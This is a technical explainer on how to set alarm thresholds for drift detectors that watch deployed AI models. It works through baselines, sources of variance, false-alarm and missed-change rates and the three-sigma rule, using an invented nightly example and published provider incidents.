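# Setting alarm thresholds for drift detectors that monitor AI models

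## What a drift alarm does and the two ways it can be wrong

A drift detector compares an AI model's current behaviour with a recorded baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. People who depend on a model run by someone else use detectors to learn that the model has changed, and companies that serve models use them to catch their own faults. The method is older than AI. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories began plotting factory measurements against limits calculated from earlier measurements of the same process, so that engineers would investigate readings outside the limits and leave ordinary variation alone.

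With AI models, as in the factory, someone has to decide how far a reading must stray before anyone acts. The practice is still new for AI models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists setting baselines and thresholds among the gaps in the field.

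### Why a deployed model changes without notice

Most applications reach a large language model through an API, an interface through which a program sends and receives text. An endpoint is one model at one provider's address. It relies on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text), and the software and machines that run the model. The provider can change any of these without changing the endpoint's name.

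Sometimes the provider replaces the whole model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company announced the switch, but Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, still calls it silent for anyone with an application already running. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, is less drastic, though training in one domain can shift answers in others. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, saves money but can alter the outputs.

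System prompts are easy to edit and hard to see from outside. In 2025, modified system prompts for xAI's Grok reached users of X in three incidents; xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Well-meant edits can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to its coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 to shorten answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after shipping it.

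Infrastructure faults can change a model's answers even when nobody has edited the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such episode. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Deployments on 25 and 26 August added a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a change that triggered a compiler bug affecting the choice of the next word. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation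 in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed the routing fix on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and Anthropic wrote that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

Nobody has a good count of how often endpoints change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none on the 19 endpoints that belonged to OpenAI. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect not to change. No provider confirmed any of the changes; two declined to give details and two did not reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in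 *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, later monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on 8. One of the 8 was Together AI's redirect, which the company's changelog corroborates.

### The parts of a detector

Setting up a detector means choosing, in this order, the questions or traffic to watch, a score, a baseline, a threshold, and what happens when the alarm sounds. This section and later ones use an example called the nightly example, which is invented, including its numbers.

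The operators of an application put the same 200 questions to their model every night and mark each answer acceptable or unacceptable. The share of unacceptable answers is the drift score, the single number that the detector computes at each check. While they believe the model is unchanged, the operators measure the score over a number of nights. These measurements, called baseline runs, have a mean of 10% (20 bad answers) and a standard deviation, or sigma, of 2.5 percentage points (5 answers). Sigma measures how far the score typically strays from the mean when nothing has changed. The operators set the threshold three sigmas above the mean, at 17.5% (35 bad answers). A higher score on any night raises the alarm, and a person then has to look for the cause, since the score does not identify one.

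The hourly monitor that Chauvin and colleagues ran in 2025 has the same parts with very different contents. Its only question is the letter "x". The model returns one token (a word or piece of a word) together with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the likeliest candidates for that token. For each candidate token *i*, the detector averages the log probability over 24 hourly samples and again over the next 24, and the drift score is the mean absolute difference between the two averages:

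S = (1/n) Σ |ā<sub>i</sub>⁽¹⁾ − ā<sub>i</sub>⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of tokens. A running mean and standard deviation over 100 such scores supply the baseline. The researchers reported a change only when the score stood at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and also exceeded 1.0. They were this strict because they had no independent record of real changes to check against. A lower threshold could have given them more than 37 changes, probably with more doubtful ones among them, so their count is partly a product of where they put the line.

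### Drift in the inputs and drift in the behaviour

Drift in the inputs means that the inputs in live traffic change. If a new group of customers asks harder questions, the share of unacceptable answers rises even though nobody has changed the model. Drift in behaviour means that the same inputs now get different answers. A score computed on live traffic combines the effects of both, and Rao and colleagues list detecting shifts in the data alone among the early difficulties of monitoring after deployment.

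The nightly example uses a fixed list of questions so that changes in the inputs can't affect the score. If the score climbs well beyond its usual range, the cause is the model, something around it such as the system prompt or the servers, or the way the operators mark the answers.

The drawback is that the detector misses faults that the list does not trigger. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a caching bug in Claude Code that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. The API was unaffected. A list of single questions, each sent to the API in a fresh session, would not have triggered the bug, so lowering the threshold would not have helped detect it. Operators who care about such faults also need to check real sessions, using a separate baseline because those scores vary for different reasons.

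### False alarms and missed changes

Even with fixed questions and an unchanged model, the score differs from night to night. A language model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, and the probabilities themselves fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues sent identical requests to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities varied around an average. They attributed this to the other requests a server handles at the same time and to differences between machines.

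In the nightly example, the drift scores form a bell curve centred on 10% when nothing has changed, which is called the null distribution. If the model changes so that twice as many of its answers are unacceptable, the scores form a bell curve of the same width centred on 20%. The right tail of the first curve overlaps the left tail of the second, so a score of 15% could come from either.

The threshold is a vertical line through this picture. The area under the unchanged curve to the right of the line is the probability of a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing has changed (a false positive, or type I error). The area under the changed curve to the left of the line is the probability of a missed change, which is a real change that raises no alarm (a false negative, or type II error). The area under the changed curve to the right of the line is the detection rate, or statistical power,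 which is the probability that one check raises the alarm after a change of a stated size.

Sliding the line one way or the other trades one error for the other. If both curves are normal distributions with a sigma of 2.5 points, the nightly example gives these figures:

| Threshold | False alarm, per night | Missed change, per night (new mean 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
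| 17.5% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.003% | 50% |

No row is best in itself; the choice depends on what each error costs the operators.

A detection rate is meaningful only for a stated size of change. The threshold of 17.5% catches a jump in the mean to 20% on 84% of nights. If a bad line in a system prompt instead raises the mean by 3 points, to 13%, the detection rate falls to about 3.6%.

The average run length is the mean number of nightly checks until an alarm. It should be long for an unchanged model and short for a changed one. If the nights are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an alarm, the average run length is 1/*p*. With the threshold at 15%, an unchanged model sets off an alarm about once in 44 nights. With the threshold at 17.5%, the 3-point change takes 28 nights on average to set off an alarm, much longer than the four days Anthropic's prompt line was in place.

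The same arithmetic applies to the routing error of August 2025. Suppose the nightly check in the example had been running against Sonnet 4 and, pessimistically, that every misrouted request returned an unacceptable answer. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the mean score would have risen from 10% to 10.7%, less than a third of a sigma, and the detection rate would have been about 0.3% a night. In the hour when misrouting reached 16%, the mean would have been above 24% and an alarm nearly certain, but only if the check ran in that hour. For more than three weeks before the load-balancing change, a detector of this size would very probably have stayed quiet at any reasonable threshold.

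### Lowering both errors at once

To lower both error rates, operators have to move the curves further apart or make them narrower. Halving sigma to 1.25 points while keeping the threshold at 15% cuts each error rate in the nightly example from 2.3% to about 0.003%. The simplest way to reduce sigma is to ask more questions. Asking four times as many halves the part of sigma that comes from chance in the individual answers, but not any part caused by something that affects all of a night's answers, such as a change of server.

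In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error of any test in one simple case. Suppose the unchanged model replies to a prompt with one of two tokens, each half the time, and the changed model always gives the same one of the two. The tester draws *n* replies before the possible change and *n* after. Whatever rule the tester uses, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a missed change is at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is about 6% for 3 replies on each side and about 0.05% for 10. Some error is unavoidable because the unchanged model's replies can all agree by chance, as three replies do one time in four, and then they look just like replies from the changed model. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other but cannot bring the total below this limit.

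Using a less noisy score can help as much as collecting a great deal more data. In their 2025 experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measured both curves. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. They compared each original with itself 1,000 times to get the null distribution, and each variant with its original 1,000 times. They measured the overlap by the probability that a score from a changed model exceeds a score from an unchanged one. A probability of 0.5 means that the score does not distinguish between the two, and 1 means that the curves do not overlap.

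The log-probability score reached 0.915 with 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens per test. A method that compares the text of whole responses reached 0.670 with about 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The method closest to the nightly example, which marks answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions as right or wrong, reached 0.878 with about 210,000 input tokens. The uncertainty ranges for the algebra questions and the log probabilities overlap, so the log probabilities' lead is uncertain. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check for a year costs $332 with the algebra questions and $0.14 with log probabilities. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. A shift in the log probabilities after the letter "x" also does not show whether the answers users receive have become worse.

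## Running the baseline and finding where its variation comes from

The threshold in the nightly example is only as accurate as the mean and sigma that the operators estimate from their baseline runs. A quick baseline can easily give a sigma that is too small, and so a threshold that is too low, because it holds constant several things that will vary once the monitor is running.

### Fixing the measurement and repeating it

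Before the first run, the operators write down everything they mean to hold constant. For the model, they record the exact text of the 200 questions, the system prompt, the model's name (with a version or date if the provider offers one), the temperature (which sets how randomly the model picks each token), the maximum length of a reply, and whether the model reasons before answering. For the marking, they record the rules for an acceptable answer. If another AI model applies those rules (an AI judge), they also record its version, settings and instructions.

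The reasoning setting is easy to forget, but a baseline recorded with reasoning on gives the wrong mean and sigma for the same model with reasoning off, and vice versa. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 180 questions about self-interest to see whether it would turn down resources and freedoms that its task did not require. It turned them down about 95% of the time with reasoning on and about 85% with reasoning off, and its answers varied more with reasoning off.

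Each baseline run repeats the whole measurement. The operators send all 200 questions again in fresh sessions, through the interface the monitor will use and at the hour it will run, and mark the new answers. Marking one stored set of answers ten times would capture only the judge's variation. A nightly monitor needs a nightly baseline, preferably over whole weeks, such as 28 nights, so that every weekday counts equally. The number of runs needed depends on how much an error in sigma would change the false-alarm rate.

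For each nightly run, the operators should record the time, every reply in full, the mark it received, the reason it ended, and any error message or version identifier that came back with it. The nightly total is enough to calculate sigma, but not to find where the variation comes from. Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that a better scorer can mark it later, as he did when he added a second judge to his study.

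Operators need to set a rule for handling failed requests before the first run, and the monitor must later follow the same rule. In his main experiments, Kaplan gave the reasoning model up to 8,000 tokens per reply. When it used them all without answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. A later experiment suggested that the retries had hidden part of the change he was trying to measure. In the nightly example, running out of tokens before answering counts as an unacceptable answer, and so does a needless refusal. Retrying after a network failure on the operators' side does no harm.

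### Chance in the individual answers

Most of the variation between runs usually comes from the model's random choice of tokens. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, through OpenAI's API, and to llama3.1-8b on a local GPU. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every reply was different from the others, with the number of distinct replies divided by the number of runs equal to 0.99 for both models.

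At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, the ratio fell to 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. Thirty identical replies would give 0.03, so these ratios correspond to about seven and three different replies in 30 runs. Swapping in synonyms or rephrasing the prompts raised the ratios to 0.57 and 0.27. The study is small and leaves out runs that ended in errors or refusals. It also counts any difference in wording, even between replies that an operator would mark alike. It shows that replies vary, but it doesn't measure how much a score such as the share of unacceptable answers would vary.

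*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the differences between replies at temperature 0 to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request gets very slightly different probabilities at different moments. Where two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

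The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Operators who run their own servers can choose to use the slower routines, but customers of an API have to accept whatever arithmetic the provider uses.

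Setting the temperature to 0 for the nightly check therefore does not remove the noise, and if the application runs at 0.7, the check would measure behaviour that users never see. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature changes the average score as well as the noise, whereas averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise without changing the expected score. It is usually better to keep the application's temperature and, if the score is too noisy, to ask each question more than once.

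### Servers, hours and weekdays

Some conditions, such as which machine runs the model, affect all of a night's answers at once, so asking more questions does not average them out. Kaplan measured the same unmodified Qwen model on several server instances and found differences of up to about 3 points on the self-interest questions. This is no bigger than ordinary noise, since two independent samples of the same model typically differed by about as much. In one comparison, a later instance scored 2.8 points lower than the first, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.6. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when he excluded replies that took no clear position, so part of it may come from how the scorer handled ambiguous replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that found larger effects,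 with infrastructure alone producing standard deviations of up to nine points in accuracy at temperature 0.

The time of a run can also affect its score. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, for a total of 6,930 queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.63. It showed no trend over the three months, which is encouraging for recording a stable baseline from a dated version of a model. But the score rose and fell in rhythms that fit a daily cycle whose shape changes over the week. These rhythms accounted for 20% of the variance, with a difference of about 0.14 between the lowest and highest points.

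A day or two of readings would not reveal this. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone moves an average of ten by about 8 points. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that server load is the cause, since a provider under heavy load may save computing power in ways that lower quality, such as sending requests to a quantized model. However, they could not see OpenAI's servers, and they tested only one problem on one model, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

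A monitor that always runs at 2 a.m. samples roughly the same point in the daily cycle each time, so the cycle mostly shifts the mean. Differences between weekdays remain and should be included in sigma. If the operators later move the check to 2 p.m., the old mean may no longer apply.

### The judge

An AI judge sometimes gives the same reply different marks. Kaplan had his scorer, a Llama model at temperature 0, mark 600 stored replies a second time, and it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the nightly example with 200 answers, a judge like that would change about three marks on a second pass, some in each direction. In Kaplan's comparisons between models, the scorer accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so a more consistent judge would have reduced the variability only slightly.

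Messing reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about judges because he asks a different question. He compares the usual standard error of an evaluation, which he calls naive, with one that also allows for the choice of judge, the wording of the prompt and other settings. In his safety and political-ideology examples, the naive figure was 53 to 70% smaller, so the fuller one was roughly two to three times as large. In the safety example, three AI judges marked 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items added another 16.7%.

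Doubling or tripling the nightly sigma because of this would be a mistake. Messing's standard error describes how far the score might have moved with a different judge or wording, but a monitor uses the same judge and wording every night. A judge that is always too strict raises the baseline mean and the later scores together.

But his figures are a good reason to worry about a judge that changes partway through. If the judge sits behind an API, its provider can replace or alter it without notice, as with any other model, and the drift score will move even though the monitored model is the same. The operators can detect this by having the judge mark the same few dozen stored replies again each night. The text of those replies never changes, so a lasting shift in their marks must come from the judging.

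### The choice of questions

The operators could have written 200 other questions that were just as good, and the model would have failed more or fewer of them. Wang calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Rerunning a fixed list of questions never reveals the data noise. This is an advantage for an alarm, because the operators want to know whether the model's behaviour on the list has changed, and the list is equally difficult every night. The data noise matters if they want to claim that 10% of all users' questions get unacceptable answers, because the list is only a sample of those questions.

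The same split explains why a fixed list varies less than the textbook formula predicts. Suppose that question i gets an unacceptable answer with probability pᵢ, that the average of these probabilities over N questions is p̄, and that the answers are independent. The variance of one night's score is then

(1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / N

where V is the variance of the pᵢ across the questions. The binomial formula, p̄(1 − p̄)/N, leaves V out. It is exact only when every question is equally likely to fail, and otherwise it is too high. A question that fails every night adds to the mean and nothing to the variation.

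### Splitting the 2.5 points

The baseline runs in the nightly example have a sigma of 2.5 points. With a mean of 10% and 200 questions, the binomial formula limits the contribution from independent random variation in the answers to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.12 points. Variances add, so the other sources contribute about √(2.5² − 2.12²), or 1.3 points.

An inconsistent judge does not explain the 1.3 points if its mistakes on different answers are independent. Each mark is still either acceptable or unacceptable, so the ceiling of 2.1 points holds for any independent marks that average 10%, whether the randomness comes from the model or the judge. The 1.3 points must then come from something that pushes many marks the same way on the same night, such as a different group of servers, a busy hour, or a judge whose standards have shifted. A remainder of this size is plausible, since the weekly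 rhythm in the GPT-4o study had an amplitude of about 1.6 points.

The 1.3 points are also a minimum, because the questions in a real list are not equally hard. If 10 of the 200 questions fail every night and each of the other 190 fails about one night in 19, the mean is still 20 bad answers, but independent chance gives a standard deviation of only 3.1 answers, or 1.5 points. Conditions that vary from night to night would then account for about 2 points.

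The operators can do this calculation from their own record if they have kept the marks for each question. They find the share fᵢ of the n nights on which question i failed, add up fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) over all the questions, multiply by n/(n − 1), and take the square root. The result is the standard deviation, in answers, that the nightly totals would have if the questions failed independently. They compare it with the actual standard deviation of the nightly totals, which is 5 answers in the example. Wang recommends using the question-level record because the spread of a handful of run averages is a poor estimate of prediction noise. The split will still be rough, because sigma estimated from 28 nights is uncertain by about 0.3 points.

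Separating the two sources of variation helps when the operators want a smaller sigma. Asking every question four times a night halves the 2.1 points of within-night variation but doesn't change the 1.3 points of night-to-night variation, so sigma falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. If the night-to-night part is larger, more answers hardly help, and the operators would do better to spread the questions over several hours or find out what differs between the nights.

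### Paraphrases of one question

Rewording existing questions is an easy way to lengthen the list, but the new answers are not independent evidence, because a model that gets a question wrong in one wording will often get it wrong in the others. Statisticians call each group of related answers a cluster. If each cluster holds m answers and any two answers in a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. With 40 questions in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones.

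Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and had a model produce six paraphrases of each. To calculate his intervals, he resampled whole questions with all their paraphrases rather than single replies. His design effect measures how much the correlation among paraphrases widens the intervals compared with treating every reply as independent. It ranged from 0.9 to 3.0 in six comparisons, and was lowest for two versions of Qwen that differed by 1.2 points and highest for two versions that differed by 43.

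That pattern makes sense. While a model is unchanged, the random variation in its answers to one wording has little to do with the variation in another, so paraphrases reduce the noise almost as well as separate questions would. Once something changes how the model handles the underlying question, the results for all the wordings move together. Six comparisons on two small models can't settle the matter, but they suggest that paraphrases help steady a baseline without widening the range of faults the list can catch. Paraphrases shouldn't be counted as new questions in the binomial formula. A sigma measured from whole repeated runs already includes whatever correlation there was on those nights.

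### What one afternoon of runs leaves out

The table compares sigma calculated from ten runs of the list in one afternoon with sigma from a month of nightly runs.

| Source of variation | Ten runs in one afternoon | One run a night for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Included | Included |
| Batch effects | Only at that afternoon's server load | Included, at the monitor's hour |
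| Judge's inconsistency on single replies | Included | Included |
| Differences between servers | Perhaps a few servers | Mostly included |
| Hour of the day | One stretch of the day, probably the wrong one | Fixed by the schedule |
| Weekday | Left out | Included |
| Choice of questions | Left out | Left out, and not needed for the alarm |

In the nightly example, the afternoon's runs would show the 2.1 points of variation that come from chance in the answers, but little or none of the 1.3 points that vary from night to night. A threshold three sigmas above the 10% mean would then be 16.4%. Because the true nightly sigma is 2.5 points, an unchanged model would exceed that threshold about once in 180 nights (0.5%), compared with once in 740 for the correct threshold.

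The mean can also be wrong. If conditions that afternoon were slightly favourable and the runs averaged 8.7%, the threshold would be near 15%, and false alarms would occur about once every 47 nights.

Fifty runs in the same afternoon would only estimate the wrong sigma more precisely. Messing found the same effect with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. When he used one judge and one prompt, the naive 95% intervals contained the true value reasonably often with 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data narrowed the interval around that one judge's average, which was not the quantity he wanted. He advises readers to treat any interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

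### Checking whether successive runs are related

The operators should plot the scores by date before they calculate anything. The usual formulas assume that each night's score is independent of the others. If a busy week or a particular group of servers affects several nights in a row, neighbouring scores will be similar, and a month of runs will contain less information than a month of independent scores would.

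The simplest check is the correlation between each night's score and the next:

r₁ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the score on night t and x̄ is the mean. For 28 independent nights, r₁ will usually fall between about −0.38 and 0.38. In the nightly example, however, a value in that range is only weak evidence that the nights are independent. Chance variation in the answers, which is independent from night to night, makes up as much as 72% of the variance. Even if the rest of the variation carried over unchanged from one night to the next, the true correlation would be only 0.28, and a month of runs would often fail to show it.

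Ignoring such a correlation makes the baseline mean seem moderately more precise than it is. If the correlation between neighbouring runs is φ and fades as φ², φ³ and so on over longer gaps, then n runs give as much information about the mean as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ at 0.25, 28 nightly runs are worth about 17 independent ones. The remedy is a longer baseline, because adding more runs to the same month would make neighbouring runs more alike.

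The problem is worse when checks are frequent. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitor moves its two 24-hour windows forward by only one hour between scores, so successive scores share nearly all their data. The 100 scores used to calculate each running standard deviation span only 147 hours, enough for three comparisons that do not overlap. This is another reason to use a threshold as strict as theirs.

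### A baseline that already contains a change

Operators have to assume that the model stayed the same while they recorded the baseline, and often they can't verify it. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, a 28-night baseline has about a 6% chance of containing one. On endpoints from Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate (2.2 a year), the chance is about 16%. Their detector was very sensitive, and some of the changes it flagged would hardly move a score as coarse as the share of unacceptable answers.

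A large change in the middle of the record can make the threshold much too high. Suppose the rate of unacceptable answers in the nightly example had jumped from 10% to 15% after 14 of the 28 nights. The operators would calculate a mean of 12.5% and a sigma of about 3.5 percentage points, and they would set the threshold at 23%. A later rise to 20% would then trigger the alarm on about 11% of nights, compared with 84% under the correct threshold.

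A step of that size is visible on the plot and in a comparison of the two halves of the record. The difference between two 14-night averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a 5-point step is far larger than the noise, but a 1-point step is not. The marks for individual questions can reveal changes that the total hides. If a dozen questions were acceptable almost every night until the 15th and have failed ever since, something changed on that date, even if other questions improved and the total barely moved. Provider changelogs and version identifiers are worth checking for the same dates. Where the endpoint returns log probabilities, a cheap hourly check of them alongside the baseline can help to date a change.

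If the operators find a change and are content with the changed model, they should discard the nights before the change and extend the record until it is long enough again.

A fault that was present from the first night is harder to find, because the record looks steady. Anyone who had started a baseline for Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of August 2025 would have recorded Anthropic's routing error as part of normal service. Analyzing the runs cannot expose such a fault, so the operators need an outside standard, such as the results from when they first accepted the model for use. They should ask whether a mean of 10% is good enough before asking how much it varies.

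### Whether to drop outliers

Most records contain a night or two that looks wrong. Operators should remove a night only for a reason other than its score. If their own network failed and 60 questions never reached the model, they can remove that night because its score doesn't measure the model. A night with 34 bad answers and no known cause should stay, because similar nights will occur when the monitor is running.

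Removing high scores because they are high makes sigma too small. In the nightly example, dropping every run more than two sigmas from the mean would give a sigma of about 2.2 points and a threshold of 16.6%. An unchanged model would then set off about three times as many false alarms as it would with the full record.

The monitor has to follow the same rule for excluding runs as the baseline. If a network failure disqualifies a baseline run, the same failure during monitoring should lead to a repeat of the check, not an alarm. It helps to read the replies from an unusual night before excluding them. Messing had to exclude one of his five prompt versions from a test on multiple-choice questions because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. The model wrote longer answers, the length limit cut many of them off, and counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance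 due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Truncated replies in a baseline might have a similarly ordinary cause, or they might be the first sign that the provider has changed something.

### When to record a new baseline

After a planned model update, the old baseline no longer applies, even when the new model is better. Suppose an update halves the rate of unacceptable answers in the nightly example to 5%. Chance variation in the answers now contributes at most 1.5 points. If the night-to-night part stays at 1.3 points, sigma is about 2 points and the three-sigma threshold should be near 11%. If the threshold were left at 17.5%, the new model's failure rate could triple to 15% and the alarm would sound on only about one night in six.

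The same applies when the operators deliberately change anything they hold constant, including the system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, questions and hour of the check. They need to measure both the mean and sigma again, not just add the improvement in the mean to the old threshold.

If the provider keeps the old version available alongside the new one for a while, the operators can run the list on both versions the same nights. The difference between the two sets of results then gives a cleaner measure of the update's effect, because conditions that affect both versions alike largely cancel out. The operators will also have part of the new baseline by the day of the switch.

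A new judge takes less work if the old replies are still on file, because the monitored model does not have to answer anything again. The operators have the new judge mark all the replies from the existing baseline, night by night, and calculate a new mean and sigma from those marks.

An unexplained alarm is a poor reason to record a new baseline. If operators record one whenever the score moves, they accept each change as normal without investigating it. A rolling baseline, which recalculates the mean from recent runs, can have the same effect automatically.

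## The mean-plus-three-sigma rule

Once the baseline runs have given a mean and a sigma, the quickest way to get a threshold is to add three sigmas to the mean:

threshold = x̄ + 3s

Here x̄ is the mean of the baseline scores and s is their standard deviation, used to estimate sigma. The operators in the nightly example got 17.5% this way. The rule's often-quoted false-alarm rate of one check in 741 assumes that the score is normally distributed and that the operators know its true mean and sigma. Often neither assumption holds for real monitors.

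### Why Shewhart chose three

Shewhart drew his first control chart in a one-page memo in May 1924. *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931) explains his reasons for the limits at length, and those reasons depend less on probability theory than the use of sigma might imply. An engineer would need to know the exact distribution of the measurements to find limits that an unchanged process would cross with some exact probability, and Shewhart thought engineers hardly ever know that distribution.

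Shewhart based his argument on costs. Suppose that a measurement from an unchanged process falls inside the limits with probability P. Over N checks, engineers will search for a nonexistent fault (1 − P)N times on average. Wider limits reduce these searches but miss more real faults, so some pair of limits should cost least. Shewhart expected the cheapest pair to differ from one kind of measurement to another, and to lie at unequal distances from the mean. But a factory needed one rule for nearly everything it measured. "Experience indicates that t = 3 seems to be an acceptable economic value," he wrote, where t is the number of sigmas.

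Chebyshev's inequality, which he also cited, is much weaker. It guarantees that at least 1 − 1/t² of any distribution lies within t standard deviations of the mean, or 89% for t = 3. An alarm that sounded on 11% of nights without drift would be useless, so the case for three sigma depends on what had worked in manufacturing. That is weaker evidence for an AI monitor, where a false alarm may mean an hour of reading replies and a missed change may mean weeks of bad answers.

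### The false-alarm rate for a normal score

Suppose that the score S of an unchanged model follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the operators know both exactly. Subtracting μ from the score and dividing by σ gives a standard normal variable z, so

P(S > μ + 3σ) = P(z > 3) = 1 − Φ(3) = 0.00135

where Φ(3) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below 3. The false-alarm rate is 0.135% per check, or one in 741. For a nightly check that is about one false alarm every two years.

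Shewhart's charts also have a lower limit, at μ − 3σ. Using both limits doubles the false-alarm rate to 0.27%, or one in 370. In the nightly example, the lower limit is 2.5%, or 5 bad answers. A drop below it can mean that the model has improved, but it can also mean that the judge has begun to accept everything, so a lower limit can be worth the extra false alarms.

The nightly score can only move in steps of half a point, so the figure of 741 is less exact than it looks. The threshold of 17.5% equals exactly 35 bad answers. Under the normal curve, the false-alarm rate is about one in 1,030 if the alarm requires 36 bad answers and about one in 540 if 35 is enough. The operators should write down which count triggers the alarm.

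### Limits estimated from a few baseline runs

Operators never know μ and σ exactly. They have x̄ and s from n baseline runs, and both contain error. Assume again that the scores are normal and that the runs are independent. The difference between a new score and x̄ then has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), because the new score and the baseline mean each vary. Dividing that difference by s√(1 + 1/n) gives a variable with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal because s is itself uncertain. The new score exceeds x̄ + 3s when

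t > 3 / √(1 + 1/n)

The middle column of this table gives the probability of that event. The last column gives the multiplier that would bring the probability back to 0.135%. This multiplier is √(1 + 1/n) times the value that the t variable exceeds 0.135% of the time.

| Baseline runs | False alarms per check with three sigmas | Multiplier for 0.135% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 4.3 |
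| 20 | 0.4% | 3.5 |
| 28 | 0.33% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 3.1 |
| Mean and sigma known | 0.135% | 3 |

The actual false-alarm rate is about 19 times the nominal rate with five runs, and about two and a half times with the 28 nights in the nightly example. Correcting the multiplier for 28 nights raises the threshold to 18.4%, and the detection rate for a rise to 20% falls from 84% to about 74%.

These rates are averages over all the baselines the operators might have recorded, and the false-alarm rate from their one baseline could be much higher or lower. With 28 nights, the estimated threshold has a standard error of about 1.1 points, mostly from the error in sigma, which the rule multiplies by three. A threshold one standard error too low gives a false alarm about once in six months, compared with about once in ten years if it is one standard error too high. In the second case, the operators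 could easily take the lack of alarms as a sign that the model is behaving well.

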